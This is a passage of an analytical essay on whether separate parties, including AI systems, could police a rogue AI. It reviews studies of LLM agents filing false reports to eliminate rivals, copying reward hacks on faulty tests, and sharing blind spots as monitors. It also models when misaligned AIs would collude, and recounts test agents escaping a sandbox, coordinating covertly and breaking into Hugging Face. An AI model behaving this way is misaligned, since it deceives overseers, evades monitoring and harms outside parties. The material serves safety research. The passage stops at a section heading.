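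Google also runs a certificate authority and some of the logs, so it can exclude its own competitors. This is close to Cowen's worry that enforcers who can shut out cheats can also shut out honest rivals.

Still, each browser maker decides for itself, and none can order another to follow it. For example, they set three different cut-off dates for Entrust, and Microsoft accepted an issuer that the others had left out. Google and Mozilla discuss many of these cases in public, using evidence that anyone can check in the logs. A browser maker that banned a competitor without good evidence would have to explain itself to the others and to every website it broke. Having to do so restrains browser makers, though it depends on outsiders paying attention.

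Browser makers can block a government's certificate, but they are not the final authority everywhere. In 2019 Kazakhstan told its citizens to install a government certificate that would let the state read their encrypted traffic, and Google, Mozilla and Apple blocked it in their browsers. In 2024, despite objections from hundreds of security researchers, the European Union adopted a law that requires browsers to recognise certain certificates from issuers that its member states supervise.

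These companies are only loosely a central authority, since there are several of them and none can compel the rest, but they are even further from being a group of equals. Their success is evidence that a few powerful gatekeepers can police an industry when the proof is public. It is little evidence of whether many small AI developers could do the same, and it suggests that the power to exclude offenders effectively may come with a concentration of power that people have other reasons to dislike.

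### Targets that need acceptance and targets that do not

Exclusion ended Symantec's certificate business but only hampered Conficker's author, even though Symantec was one of the world's largest security companies and the author may have been a single person. Symantec's certificates were useless unless other people's browsers accepted them, and Symantec had no way to make them do so. Conficker, by contrast, ran on computers whose owners had never agreed to it and mostly did not know it was there.

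Conficker needed domain names at first, and the working group used that against it, but the author could redesign the worm to need them less. A later program called Mozi, which infects devices such as home routers, needs none. Each infected device keeps a list of up to 128 others and spreads the program itself, so defenders have no central server to shut down. In late 2023 somebody, possibly its authors or the Chinese authorities, sent out an update meant to remove it. Mozi seems to have survived the update and to have kept running without its operators. About two years later, Mohammed, Smaragdakis and Griffioen, in *MoZombie*, still counted an average of about 12,500 infected devices a day, not far below estimates from 2019 and 2022.

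A target is also easier to stop when it needs many others to cooperate. A certificate issuer needs nearly every major browser to accept it, so one large browser maker can ruin it by refusing. Because Conficker's author needed only one unblocked domain name, a single uncooperative registry could undo the work of a hundred others.

A rogue AI system could be in either position, depending on what it needed. If it needed banks, customers and other companies' systems to trust it, their refusal alone could do it great harm. If it needed only computing power, it would be more like Conficker, because one careless supplier or a set of stolen machines might be enough.

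## AI agents that report and punish each other in experiments

In the cases so far, people decided whom to punish, even when software did the blocking. If AI systems policed each other, they would make many of these decisions themselves. Since 2025, researchers have studied how language models make such decisions in simulated markets, in the public-goods games that economists run with students, and on Moltbook, a social network for AI agents.

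### Three simulated competitions

Ye and Steinhardt put language models into three settings for up to 15 rounds, with rules adapted from real policies.

In the marketing setting, 16 to 64 agents each advertise a product with one post a round. Sixty-four simulated users pick their favourite posts, and an agent earns a point for every vote. In the chatbot setting, agents meet in pairs and answer the same request, and five simulated users choose the better answer. In the fishing setting, 4 to 20 agents share a lake that starts with 3,000 fish. Each agent can catch up to 100 fish a round, and the remaining fish then breed. If 20 agents all took the maximum, they would empty the lake in their second round of fishing and earn nothing after that.

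Agents could report each other for breaking the rules, and any agent the platform removed earned nothing more. In each run, half the agents were good and half were bad.

Ye and Steinhardt made some of the bad agents by fine-tuning models (training them further) on bad advice and insecure code. Neither involved reporting competitors, but earlier research had found that such narrow training can make a model misbehave much more widely. They trained the good counterparts by the same amount on good advice and secure code, so the extra training alone could not explain any difference between the two groups.

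Other bad agents got only a prompt, which either told them to win at all costs, hinted that they could use the reporting system to remove competitors, or told them outright to do so. Including the fine-tuned agents, there were four kinds of bad agent, each tested in three settings, for a total of 12 conditions.

### When bad agents report honest ones

At first, a single report was enough to remove an agent, and nobody checked whether the report was true. In marketing and in the chatbot contest, the fine-tuned bad agents filed mostly false reports, and good agents were removed almost as fast as bad ones. Nobody had trained or told these agents to misuse the reporting system. One of them wrote that it would report a rival because "it's always good to eliminate competition".

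In fishing, the same kind of agent mostly reported real offenders. Ye and Steinhardt attribute this to the agents' incentives. A marketing agent benefits when any competitor disappears, honest or not, because the remaining agents share the votes. A fishing agent benefits most when an agent that overfishes disappears, because that protects its own future catch. The bad agents were probably no more honest in fishing, but they gained more from reporting accurately.

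Even this protection failed against agents instructed to win at all costs. In fishing, they reported others so indiscriminately that most agents were gone within three rounds.

AI developers compete for customers, so their systems would often be in the same position as the marketing agents. A company could gain from shutting out a rival's system even if that system had not gone rogue. If a rogue system threatened all of them, their position would be closer to that of the fishing agents.

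The counts of false reports are probably somewhat too high. The language model that judged which agents had broken the rules missed about a quarter of the marketing agents that a stronger judge identified as violators, so some reports counted as false may have been accurate. This is unlikely to explain the whole pattern, because the good agents filed far fewer false reports under the same judge. The pattern also appeared when Ye and Steinhardt repeated the experiment with a model from a different developer.

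### Five ways to handle a report

Ye and Steinhardt compared the system that removes everyone it receives a report about, which they call Naive, with four alternatives.

In Checked, a small language model reviews the target's recent actions and the accuser's reason. The platform removes the target only if the model finds a clear violation. But a false accuser loses nothing and can try again in the next round.

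Backfire removes the accuser if the checker rejects the report. This discourages lying, but it also removes honest agents that make a mistake or whose accurate reports the checker rejects.

RepVote gives each agent a reputation, which starts at 2/3. After v valid reports and f false ones, the reputation is

(2 + v) / (3 + v + f).

When an agent reports another, the platform adds the accuser's reputation to a suspicion score for the target. It runs a check once that score reaches 2/3, so a single report from a newcomer triggers one. An agent that has often lied has to report the same target several times or find other agents who will report it too.

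EscRepVote makes each false report count for more than the last. With a penalty factor of 3, the first false report counts as 3, the second as 6 and the third as 9, so the reputation is

(2 + v) / (3 + v + 3 × (1 + 2 + … + f)).

An agent that has filed three valid reports and three false ones has a reputation of 5/9, or 0.56, under RepVote. Under EscRepVote, the three false reports count as 18, so its reputation is only 5/24, or 0.21. Two reports from agents at 0.56 are enough to trigger a check, but it takes four from agents at 0.21.

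The larger difference between RepVote and EscRepVote is how easily a liar can restore its reputation by also filing accurate reports, a tactic Ye and Steinhardt call reputation laundering. To get its reputation back to 2/3 after ten false reports, an agent needs 20 valid ones under RepVote and 330 under EscRepVote. An agent that files 300 reports can include 100 false ones under RepVote and still end at 2/3 or above, but only nine under EscRepVote.

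Ye and Steinhardt scored each of the five systems by weighing how many rule-breakers it removed against how many innocent agents it removed. Removing agents at random scores 1, and higher is better. The first three score columns cover the fine-tuned bad agents, and the last two cover all 12 conditions.

| System | Marketing | Chatbots | Fishing | Lowest of 12 | Highest of 12 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
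| Naive | 1.33 | 1.10 | 3.14 | 0.74 | 3.14 |
| Checked | 1.89 | 1.89 | 3.76 | 0.92 | 5.07 |
| Backfire | 1.95 | 0.72 | 4.23 | 0.72 | 6.83 |
| RepVote | 2.30 | 1.41 | 7.65 | 1.25 | 7.65 |
| EscRepVote | 2.76 | 2.39 | 4.47 | 1.77 | 4.47 |

EscRepVote came first or second in 11 of the 12 conditions, and in the twelfth it missed second place by 0.01. In eight conditions, it needed less checking than Checked did.

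Backfire performed best in five conditions, all with agents whose prompts encouraged them to abuse reporting. These agents lie so often that they soon get themselves removed. But Backfire also produced the experiment's worst score, 0.72, which is worse than removing agents at random. EscRepVote would be a better choice for a platform where the kind of bad agent to expect is unknown.

In a network that ran for longer than 15 rounds, the escalating rule would eventually ruin the reputations of honest agents too, because mistakes never expire. An agent that is right 95% of the time would have a reputation of 0.68 after 100 reports but only 0.20 after 1,000, about the same as the agent above that lied half the time. Letting old mistakes expire would help, though a patient liar could exploit that as well.

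A rogue system could also spread its false reports across copies of itself. If ten copies each file one false report, each copy needs six valid reports to get back to 2/3. That is 60 in total, compared with 330 for a single agent that lied ten times. An agent with a ruined reputation might also return as a newcomer. In *Mapping Human Anti-collusion Mechanisms to Multi-agent AI Systems*, Idowu, Almasoud and Alfahid (2026) point out that a developer could change a sanctioned model by 1% and deploy it under a new name to reset its reputation.

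### What the platform does for the agents

In all five systems the agents only report, and the platform acts as a central authority. Even an agent's reputation score changes only after the platform's checker has ruled on a report.

The agents on the platform also avoid most of the difficulties that human enforcers face. Reporting only requires writing a sentence, so they have little reason to leave it to others. Targets aren't told who reported them, which makes retaliation difficult.

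Independent companies could share a checker and a set of reputations without being forced to act on either. As in medieval Iceland, they would share a judge but enforce its verdicts themselves. Each company would still have to decide whether to act on a verdict against a valuable customer or a dangerous opponent, and Ye and Steinhardt did not test that decision.

### Language models that can pay to punish

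In *Corrupted by Reasoning*, Guzman Piedrahita, Yang and colleagues (2025) tested whether language models would give up something of their own to enforce cooperation. They adapted a public-goods experiment that Gürerk and colleagues ran with people in 2006.

Seven agents play for 15 rounds. In each round, every agent receives 20 tokens and joins one of two groups. Only one of them, the sanctioning group, lets members reward and punish each other. Each agent then chooses how much to contribute to its group's project. The contributions are multiplied by 1.6 and divided equally among the group's members. Members of the sanctioning group also get another 20 tokens, and can spend one token either to give another member one token or to take three away.

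If all seven agents join the sanctioning group, a member gets back only about 0.23 tokens for each token it contributes, so it gains about 15 tokens by keeping all 20. But if each of the other six spends one token to punish it, it loses 18 tokens and ends up worse off than if it had contributed. An agent punishing alone would have to spend six tokens to have the same effect.

The table gives some of the results. A free rider here is an agent that contributes five tokens or fewer, and the last column gives the number of punishments per reward.

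| Players | Average contribution | Free-riding | Punishments per reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| People (2006 experiment) | 18.3 | near zero by the end | 1.66 |
| Llama-3.3-70B | 18.7 | 0% | 0.06 |
| GPT-4o | 13.7 | 0% | 0.00 |
| o1-mini | 5.4 | 69% | 0.60 |
| o1-preview | 9.2 | 51% | 0.08 |
| o3-mini, medium setting | 11.1 | 0% | 0.71 |
| o3-mini, high setting | 12.6 | 30% | 0.88 |

The last four rows show reasoning models, which work through a problem at length before answering. Guzman Piedrahita and colleagues conclude that reasoning models often fail to sustain cooperation. o1-mini's stated reason for its choices was that contributing nothing would maximise its own payoff. Ordinary models' explanations more often mentioned raising the project's earnings or encouraging others to contribute.

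The paper's title overstates these results. The o1 models were heavy free riders, but o3-mini on its medium setting never was, and mostly contributed the same middling amount every round. The figures for o1-preview and for o3-mini on its high setting each come from a single run, because more runs would have been too expensive. The evidence is clearest for o1-mini, which kept free-riding when the researchers changed the rules and the wording of the prompt.

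All the models preferred rewards to punishment, whereas people punished more often than they rewarded. At these prices, a reward only moves a token from one player to another. Rewards can still make contributing worthwhile, but the group has to keep paying them for as long as it wants cooperation, whereas a threat of punishment costs nothing while everyone obeys. Rewards would also be little use against a rogue system that could take more than the others were willing to give it.

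The cooperative models had little reason to punish because their groups contained no free riders, so the results don't show that they were unwilling to. A better test would be to put a persistent free rider in a group of Llama agents and see whether they pay to stop it.

#### Whether newer models behave the same way

The experiment ran in early 2025 on models that are now well behind the best ones. Later results are mixed. *LLM Agents as Static Level-k Players in Behavioural Games* (Teo, 2026) reports that Li and Shirado (2025) also found that reasoning models free-ride more in public-goods games. It summarises a 2026 benchmark by Affonso in which 25 models played 38 games and cooperation varied 48-fold between models. In a network of systems from different developers, one developer's agents might therefore do most of the enforcement while another's did almost none.

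In Teo's own experiments, four agents built on Qwen 2.5, an older family of models, played ten rounds of the standard public-goods game. Their contributions stayed flat or rose over the rounds, whereas human contributions usually decline. The models cooperated more when the game had no fixed end, but they did not keep more for themselves when told they had reached the final round. Teo concludes that they were applying a general association between long games and cooperation rather than working out what would happen next.

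The models in Affonso's benchmark did stop cooperating in the last round of games with a known end. Those models came from many developers, so the difference may be due to their capabilities or training. The difference matters for policing because a threat of exclusion, like the one in Greif's model, only influences an agent that considers the future.

### Rebukes on Moltbook

Moltbook lets researchers see what agents do outside a designed game. It looks much like Reddit, with posts, comments and votes, and drew more than 100,000 agents within weeks of opening in January 2026.

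The agents on Moltbook are not fully independent of people. *When Agents Talk* (2026) explains that human operators write files setting out their agents' beliefs, personalities and posting rules. Some people also got around the site's checks to run large spam campaigns. A rebuke on the site may therefore reflect what an operator asked for, and the offender may be a person.

It is also unclear how many developers' models are involved. *The Moltbook Observatory Archive* (2026) describes a varied population of agents with independent operators, but different operators can use the same model. Zerhoudi, Ghosh Dastidar and colleagues (2026) found in *Form Without Function* that only 1.5% of agents name their model in their profiles, and that 89% of those name Anthropic's Claude.

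#### Whether agents object to bad behaviour

Manik and Wang (2026), in *OpenClaw Agents on Moltbook*, examined 39,026 posts and 5,712 comments. They found that 18.4% of the posts contained words that tell the reader to do something, such as "run" or "must". Replies to these posts were more likely than replies to other posts to contain warnings such as "unsafe" or "don't do this". The method does not distinguish dangerous instructions from harmless ones, so the result shows that agents warn each other more about instructions, but not that they recognise which ones are dangerous.

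The effect was also small. *Emergent Decentralized Regulation in a Purely Synthetic Society* (Manik and Wang, 2026) used a similar measure on the same archive and found that a one-standard-deviation increase in instructional language raised the odds of a corrective reply by about 14%. For example, if 5% of replies to a typical post were corrective, that increase would raise the share to about 5.7%.

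Agents also complained about spam. In February 2026, posts that "minted" a digital token called mbc-20 flooded the site, making up 96% of all posts on one day. *MoltNet* (Feng, Huang and colleagues, 2026) found 886 posts discussing the flood in communities unrelated to cryptocurrency, and 305 of those posts were complaints. Some of the complaints came from communities that the spam had not reached. But there were about 600,000 minting posts across the site, nearly 2,000 for every complaint the researchers counted.

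#### Whether the objections had any effect

The evidence that rebukes changed anything is weak. Manik and Wang could compare the comments before and after the first rebuke in 32 discussions. Instructional language became less common afterwards, but that might have happened anyway as the discussions moved on. They also followed individual agents through their next 5, 10 or 20 contributions after a rebuke and found no statistically clear change.

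One likely reason is that offenders often did not see the rebuke. Zerhoudi and colleagues studied 1.3 million posts and 6.7 million comments over 40 days, and found that 91% of authors never commented in their own discussions. Most Moltbook agents posted for a short time and then stopped, so they did not have to keep facing their critics as people in a village would.

Agents also rarely downvoted posts or comments, although this was the one simple sanction they had. The 6.7 million comments received 1,084 downvotes. Posts received more, but only about six for every 1,000 upvotes, whereas downvotes typically make up 10–20% of votes on Reddit. Leaked passwords and discussions of how to attack computers stayed on the site.

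Rules from the platform had much clearer effects. Moltbook agents regularly download a file of instructions from the site and follow it. When the site limited what new agents could do in their first 24 hours, they took 88% fewer actions on average during that period. When it told agents not to promote cryptocurrency in the main community, such posts there fell by 83%, from about 24,000 a day to about 4,200. Some of that drop came from a general decline in posting, and cryptocurrency posts surged again later in the month after the site changed its rules.

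Zerhoudi and colleagues found that agents ignored general advice, such as to upvote good posts, until the site made it a step in the checklist they carried out. These before-and-after comparisons cannot rule out other causes, but they suggest that the shortage of downvotes may reflect the checklist more than what the agents could do. Operators could each tell their own agents to check for offenders and vote them down, which would keep the policing decentralized. If every agent took that instruction from the same website, whoever controlled the website's checklist could decide whom the agents punished.

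## Whether AI systems from different developers fail separately

Ten monitoring systems are far better than one if they make different mistakes, but hardly better if they all make the same ones. Suppose each system misses 30% of attacks. If their misses are independent, all ten miss the same attack 0.3¹⁰ of the time, or about six times in a million. But if 20 of those 30 percentage points come from a shared weakness that makes them all miss the same attacks, all ten miss about 20% of attacks.

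| Number of monitors | All miss, if misses are independent | All miss, with the shared blind spot |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 30% | 30% |
| 2 | 9% | 21.3% |
| 3 | 2.7% | 20.2% |
| 10 | 0.0006% | 20.0% |

In the last column, each monitor also misses one in eight of the attacks outside the blind spot, so it misses 30% in total. Adding a second monitor helps somewhat, and the rest add almost nothing. A developer that tested only its own monitor would find a 30% miss rate whether or not the monitors shared a blind spot. An attacker who discovered the blind spot could use it every time, and then the monitors would miss far more than 20% of attacks.

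### How often different models make the same mistake

Most of the evidence comes from exam questions, because researchers can check the answers. In *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models*, Kim, Garg and colleagues (2025) measured how often two models gave the same wrong answer when both were wrong. The average was 60% for 71 models on a Stanford leaderboard, where random picks from the three wrong options would match 33% of the time. It was 42% for 349 models on a Hugging Face leaderboard, where most questions had ten options and random picks would match 13% of the time.

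Sharing a developer raised these figures by only 2 and 7 percentage points. On the Stanford leaderboard, accuracy had a larger effect. The regression implies that two models from different companies, each one standard deviation more accurate than average, would give the same answer on about 74% of the questions they both got wrong. Different companies may also offer the same underlying model. One Google model and one from the company Writer gave the same answer on 99.9% of the questions they both missed, and Kim and colleagues knew of no public statement linking the two.

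Accurate models agree often simply because both are right. Goel, Strüber and colleagues (2025), in *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight*, allow for this with a measure called CAPA:

(observed agreement − expected agreement) / (1 − expected agreement).

Expected agreement is how often two independent models of the same accuracy would give the same answer. If each is right on 70% of questions with four options, both would be right 0.7² of the time and they would give the same wrong answer 0.3²/3 of the time, so expected agreement is 52%. If they actually agree on 76%, their score is (0.76 − 0.52)/(1 − 0.52), or 0.5, while independent models would score 0. The full measure also accounts for how confident each model is in each option.

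Goel and colleagues sorted 130 models into five groups by accuracy, then compared each model with those from other developers in its group. The more accurate the models were, the more similar their mistakes.

In the same study, nine models marked other models' answers without an answer key. They gave higher marks to models that resembled them, even after an adjustment for accuracy. One large Qwen model rated a small Qwen model 71% correct and a large Llama model 67% correct, although on the multiple-choice version of the questions the small Qwen model had scored 41% and the Llama model 51%. A watcher might be similarly lenient towards a rogue system that resembled it.

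### Whether newer models are more independent

The models in those two studies are now old, but newer models also share many mistakes. Hossain, Yousefi and Lim (2026), in *Agreement Overstates Evidence*, asked GPT-5.6, Claude Opus 5 and Grok 4.5 which of two answers was better. Each was right 91–93% of the time, but their errors had an average correlation of 0.56, where 0 would mean no relationship and 1 identical errors. Pairs of them made the same error 7.7 times as often as independent judges would. At an error rate of 8%, two judges would therefore be wrong together on about 5% of examples instead of 0.6%. In the example of the ten monitors, the correlation between any two is 0.58, so the example is plausible.

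With such a correlation, a formula from survey statistics can estimate how many independent judges a group is equivalent to. If n judges' errors have an average correlation of ρ, the formula gives n / (1 + (n − 1)ρ). *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes* (Kohli, 2026) tested nine models from seven families on whether one sentence follows from another. Their errors had an average correlation of 0.39, which makes the nine models equivalent to about 2.2 independent judges. Adding more models with the same correlation could not raise that number above 2.6. All nine models were wrong on the same 51 of 1,000 questions, while fewer than one such question would be expected if their errors were independent.

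In Kohli's test, a model counts as wrong when it disagrees with the majority of 100 people, and those people disagreed about many questions. But even on the questions where at least 80% of them agreed, the nine models were equivalent to only 2.7 independent judges.

Correlations between pairs of monitors also don't determine how often the whole group fails together. For example, three monitors might each miss half of all attacks, with no correlation between any two of them. If either zero or two monitors miss each attack, with the four possible combinations equally likely, all three never fail on the same attack. If either one or three miss each attack, again with four equally likely combinations, the correlation between each pair is still zero, but all three fail on a quarter of attacks.

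Chen (2026), in *When Does Combining Language Models Help?*, proves this point in general and directly measures how often a whole group of models fails together. All 67 models, from 21 providers, failed the same 17 of 330 mathematics problems, or 5.2%, more than twice the 2.3% predicted from pairwise correlations. Seventeen is a small number, however, and an error in a problem's answer key would also make every model appear to fail it.

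### Whether one correct watcher is enough

A network does not have to decide by majority vote, and *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026) shows how much the decision rule could matter. When models got a question wrong, they chose the same wrong option 87% of the time on average. A majority vote of 15 models was right on 84.3% of questions, compared with 90.5% for the best single model. At least one model was right on 98.4% of questions.

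If one monitor notices an attack, it can warn the rest. But if the others share a blind spot, they may examine the evidence and find nothing wrong. Ye and Steinhardt's Backfire rule would then remove the only agent that was right. Acting on every warning would instead increase false accusations. If ten monitors each wrongly flag 1% of innocent systems, independently of one another, together they flag almost 10%.

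Choosing watchers from different developers seems to help only a little. Gorbett, Shaham and Jana (2026), in *Decomposing and Detecting Shared Error Across Models*, studied how often two models both accept a false claim. If their error rates are p₁ and p₂ and their errors have a correlation of ρ, the answer is

p₁p₂ + ρ√(p₁(1 − p₁)p₂(1 − p₂)).

With 15 open models, pairing models from different families instead of the same one lowered the correlation from 0.36 to 0.26. If both models had an error rate of 20%, by this formula their shared errors would fall from 9.8% to 8.2%. Halving each error rate while keeping the higher correlation would reduce them to 4.2%. The actual drop from cross-family pairing was smaller than the formula's, from 9.8% to 8.9%. When Gorbett and colleagues used another method to read the models' judgments from their internal activity, cross-family pairs did slightly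 worse than same-family pairs.

Other kinds of variety look more useful. In Hossain and colleagues' test, the errors of a leading model and a small open one had a correlation of only 0.07. Adding five small models to six leading ones raised the effective number of independent votes from 1.9 to 3.8, although a majority vote of the three strongest models alone was still more accurate. Tieman and Markou (2026), in *Inferred Generative-Process Diversity Predicts Correlated Failure Across Language Models*, measured how differently 38 models write by how well their responses could be compressed together. Under majority vote, groups of five chosen for variety on this measure gave about a tenth fewer wrong answers than equally capable groups. This modest gain required no knowledge of how the models were trained.

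Watchers can also differ in what they see. A server firm sees network traffic and a bank sees payments, so an attack that looks ordinary to one may look odd to the other even if both run the same model. The exam studies could not measure this advantage because every model got the same questions.

### Why the errors coincide

Shared failures likely have several causes. Developers train on much of the same internet text, so their models can learn the same misconceptions. They may also train on text that other companies' models wrote, which can pass one model's mistakes on to its competitors. They also use similar methods to turn a raw language model into a helpful assistant.

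The evidence does not settle how much each of these matters. Goel and colleagues found that the trend towards similar mistakes was stronger in models trained to follow instructions, and that using a different architecture might not be enough to avoid it. Hossain and colleagues applied one common training method to three small models, and the correlation between their errors fell slightly, from 0.17 to 0.15. So that method alone probably doesn't explain why the leading models are so similar.

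The difficulty of the questions seems to explain little of the correlation in errors among leading models. When Hossain and colleagues adjusted for difficulty, using the small models' results, the correlation barely changed on one of their two datasets and fell from 0.42 to 0.38 on the other. *Decision Models vs. LLMs as Rubric Judges* (2026) found that language models also shared errors with a different kind of model built for making judgments. It lists shared training and overly literal reading among the possible causes but could not separate them.

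Exam questions are an imperfect guide to attacks, and they could overstate or understate how often monitors would fail together. Monitors that see different evidence may fail more independently than models taking the same exam, but a clever attacker would look for whatever all the monitors miss.

### When watchers copy the offence

A watcher may notice an offence and then join in. Tieman and Markou suggest this happened in the 2026 Hugging Face attack, where refusals were rare. In *Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking*, Vaid (2026) studied a milder offence in 17 experiments with about 20,000 agents. Each agent had to write a program that passed a set of tests, but one test was faulty, so correct code always failed it. The instructions forbade writing code just to satisfy a test and told agents to stop and explain if they could not finish honestly.

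When agents running OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Luna worked alone, 7% cheated. In teams of 4 or 16, agents could see their teammates' earlier code and whether an automatic check had accepted it. Of those that saw an accepted cheat, 94% cheated, compared with 4% of those that saw only honest work.

Rejecting the cheat reduced cheating but did not stop it. In another experiment, an AI reviewer rejected all but one of 172 cheats, and 34% of the agents that saw them still cheated. Vaid suggests that an accepted cheat signals that the group permits cheating and also shows agents how to do it. Rejecting the cheat removes that signal, but agents can still learn the method from it. A network that shared detailed reports of attacks might therefore teach some of its members to carry them out, though Vaid did not test reports that left out the method.

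One planted cheater was also enough to spread cheating through networks of 256 agents, in which each agent saw the code of six neighbours. The share of cheats rose from 11% to 30% in three rounds, but only to 12% if honest agents posted warnings. In the smaller teams, 20% of agents cheated after a warning if nobody had yet accepted the cheat, compared with 82% if it had already passed the check.

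None of these live teams mixed models from different developers. However, Vaid separately showed other developers' models a cheat that had been accepted. Small open models from Meta and Alibaba became more likely to cheat, but Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5 reported the faulty test all 84 times. A mixed network might therefore include some models that refuse to cheat, but it would be hard to know in advance which ones. Vaid mentions another study in which an earlier Claude model copied cheats far more often than GPT-5.5 did.

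Cheating on a faulty test is also very different from attacking a company. All 3,055 agents in the large networks followed the rule when they moved on to a second problem, so the cheating did not always continue.

### When every watcher leaves it to another

Watchers can also fail by doing nothing. *Aligning AI Teams* (Srinivasan, Matthews and colleagues, 2026) compared single agents with teams of one manager and eight programmers. In one task, the agents had to write a program that decided which hospital patients to treat for sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. The program had to catch at least 95% of cases and keep the average cost below $1,000 per patient. It could not do both, so the agents had to choose between patient safety and lower costs.

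Programs written by teams running Anthropic's Mythos Preview caught a share of cases 59 percentage points lower than programs written by a single agent. The gap was about 35 points for Claude Opus 4.6 and 4.7, and 5 or less for two less capable models. In a second task, recommending news articles without spreading misinformation, Mythos Preview had the smallest gap, at 3 points, and the other models' gaps were 12 to 17. A model's behaviour alone or in one kind of team was therefore a poor guide to its behaviour in another kind of team.

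Srinivasan and colleagues attribute much of the sepsis gap to diffusion of responsibility, in which each member of a group does less because others could act. Agents in teams were less likely to test the finished program on real data, so they were less likely to discover that it was missing patients. When they did discover this, they were less likely to try to fix it. Across the models, single agents scored 24 points higher on average, but the gap fell to 4 points after the researchers accounted for these three behaviours. The explanation worked less well for the news task.

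This looks like the volunteer's dilemma, except that the agents were mostly keeping to their assigned jobs, not trying to spare themselves effort or risk. People often want AI systems to behave this way. A bank's payment-screening system might likewise notice an attack on a server firm and treat it as somebody else's job.

In the sepsis task, telling every programmer that they were personally responsible for safety did not reliably close the gap, and neither did having them review each other's work. The most reliable remedy was to name one programmer as safety lead, with permission to change anyone's code, and have the manager write down the safety requirements. Przepiorka and Diekmann's players had a similar advantage when everyone could see who should act. But a manager appointed the safety lead in the sepsis task, whereas independent companies would have to agree on one themselves. Each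 team ran on a single Anthropic model, so the experiment does not show whether a mixed team would have been better at noticing safety problems.

### Whether different systems would conspire

None of these failures requires a plan, but watchers could also agree to cover for a rogue system. Drexler argued in *Reframing Superintelligence* (2019), and again in his later essay *AI Safety Without Trusting AI*, that people could prevent this without trusting any individual system. A conspiracy is hard to sustain if it needs many members and a single defector can ruin it. It is harder still if the members have different histories and opposed aims, cannot communicate freely, and know little about their situation. Drexler also recommends having each system make separate decisions with no memory of earlier ones, so that it cannot build a relationship with the others.

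He points out that engineers have ordinary reasons to build systems this way. They already want several systems to propose answers and several others to look for mistakes, and any one of these critics might expose the rest.

Suppose a conspiracy needs 20 systems to stay silent, and each has a 10% chance of exposing it. If they decide independently, the chance that all stay silent is 0.9²⁰, or about 12%. If they are so alike that they all make the same decision, the chance is 90%. Drexler's argument therefore depends on the systems deciding independently. The studies of shared errors call that independence into question, although systems that make the same mistakes would not necessarily make the same decision about exposing a conspiracy.

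Drexler was also writing about systems that answer questions for an operator who controls what each one sees. By contrast, systems that police each other across the internet would need to exchange warnings, and sanctions such as shunning work best when members deal with each other repeatedly. The conditions that help human cartels, according to Idowu and colleagues, include a small group that deals repeatedly, can observe its members and can punish those who cheat. Much of what would help AI systems control an offender would therefore help them conspire too, which is close to Cowen's worry about protection companies. They might not even need to communicate, since Idowu and colleagues describe simulated pricing programs that learned to keep prices high without doing so.

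The main reply to Drexler is that systems with different goals can still share an interest. *A Common-Sense Case For Mutually-Misaligned AGIs Allying Against Humans* argues that misaligned systems would side with one another if people tried to play them off against each other. Two systems might want to use the world's resources for completely different purposes, but neither could if people stayed in control.

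Suppose each system values taking control at 1, shutdown at 0, and continuing to work for people at 0.2. If a system exposes the plot, it gets 0.2. If it joins a plot with an 80% chance of success and then has an even chance of beating its partner, it can expect 0.4, so it joins even though the two have different goals. A weaker system with only a 20% chance of beating its partner can expect 0.16, so it exposes the plot. Such alliances would be least stable when one member expects to be betrayed.

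Critics add that very capable systems might predict each other's choices well enough to cooperate without making an agreement, while people could not predict them nearly as well. This would undermine Drexler's limits on communication. The experiments on current systems do not test this claim about future ones.

People can also make betrayal more attractive. In the example, any reward above 0.4 would make even the stronger system expose the plot. Competition authorities similarly grant immunity to the first cartel member to confess, and Idowu and colleagues propose similar immunity for AI agents. They report that the truck maker MAN avoided a fine of about €1.2 billion by revealing a price-fixing cartel to the European Commission, while the other members had to pay €2.93 billion. But the cartel had lasted a long time before MAN confessed, and MAN could rely on the Commission to keep its promise.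 A network with no central authority would need another way to make its promises believable.

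## The Hugging Face intrusion of July 2026

In July 2026, hundreds of AI agents that OpenAI was testing escaped their test environment and broke into Hugging Face, a company whose website hosts AI models and datasets. Several parties were in a position to stop them: the other agents in the test, Hugging Face, a firm whose servers the agents were using, and OpenAI. None of the three companies could give the others orders, so the case is a real test of policing by separate parties. Unlike the experiments described so far, it was not confined to a setting built by researchers, and outsiders could get hurt.

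### How the intrusion unfolded

The agents were taking ExploitGym, a test of whether a model can exploit a given software flaw. OpenAI had switched off the filters that normally block hacking to measure the models' full ability. Many tasks seem to have been impossible by accident. According to OpenAI's technical report on the incident, no model had ever solved 198 of the 898 tasks, and these made up 93% of the tasks that agents discussed with each other.

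Agents that could not solve their task looked for ways to cheat. OpenAI had meant to isolate them from one another, but they discovered they could leave messages in a shared software store and used it as a message board. Most of those that targeted Hugging Face were trying to learn how the test was scored. They believed an automated scorer would read the record of their work and reject any answer they had obtained improperly.

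They were apparently wrong about this. *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026) concluded that OpenAI used no such check, so the agents could have passed with answers they had already worked out. Wijk and Cotra work at METR, which evaluates AI models for dangerous abilities, and Greenblatt is chief scientist at Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation. The three spent six days at OpenAI's offices and had about 1,300 transcripts of the agents' reasoning and actions.

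| Date in 2026 | What happened |
|---|---|
| 27 June | OpenAI staff trace an alert to agents using the software store as a message board, and let the test continue |
| 5–7 July | OpenAI finds that agents had taken control of the store, rebuilds it and resumes testing |
| 8 July | Agents reach the internet and start a new message board |
| 10 July | An agent finds working Hugging Face credentials that were exposed online |
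| 11 July | Agents enter Hugging Face's systems |
| 12 July | Many of the agents stop running at the same moment |
| 13 July | Hugging Face locks out the rest |
| 16 July | Hugging Face discloses the attack without knowing who was behind it |
| 19 July | OpenAI notices suspicious activity in its own systems and begins to stop the tests |
| 20 July | OpenAI connects its agents to the breach |
| 21 July | OpenAI says so publicly |

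OpenAI's staff detected the agents' behaviour well before the breach but did not recognise it as an offence serious enough to act on. By 26 May, one team had watched an agent use a message board and reach the internet without permission. A month later, the staff on call understood that agents were using the software store to communicate and move around the network, but advised that nobody needed to stop the test. OpenAI concedes that some of these signs could have prompted an earlier response.

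The agents had a fairly clear idea that they were breaking a rule. Their instructions told them to use only one specified flaw, and in the transcripts that Wijk and colleagues checked, the agents often acknowledged that attacking Hugging Face was outside the task. This weakens Alan Woodward's objection that the agent had only done what it was asked.

### What the other agents did

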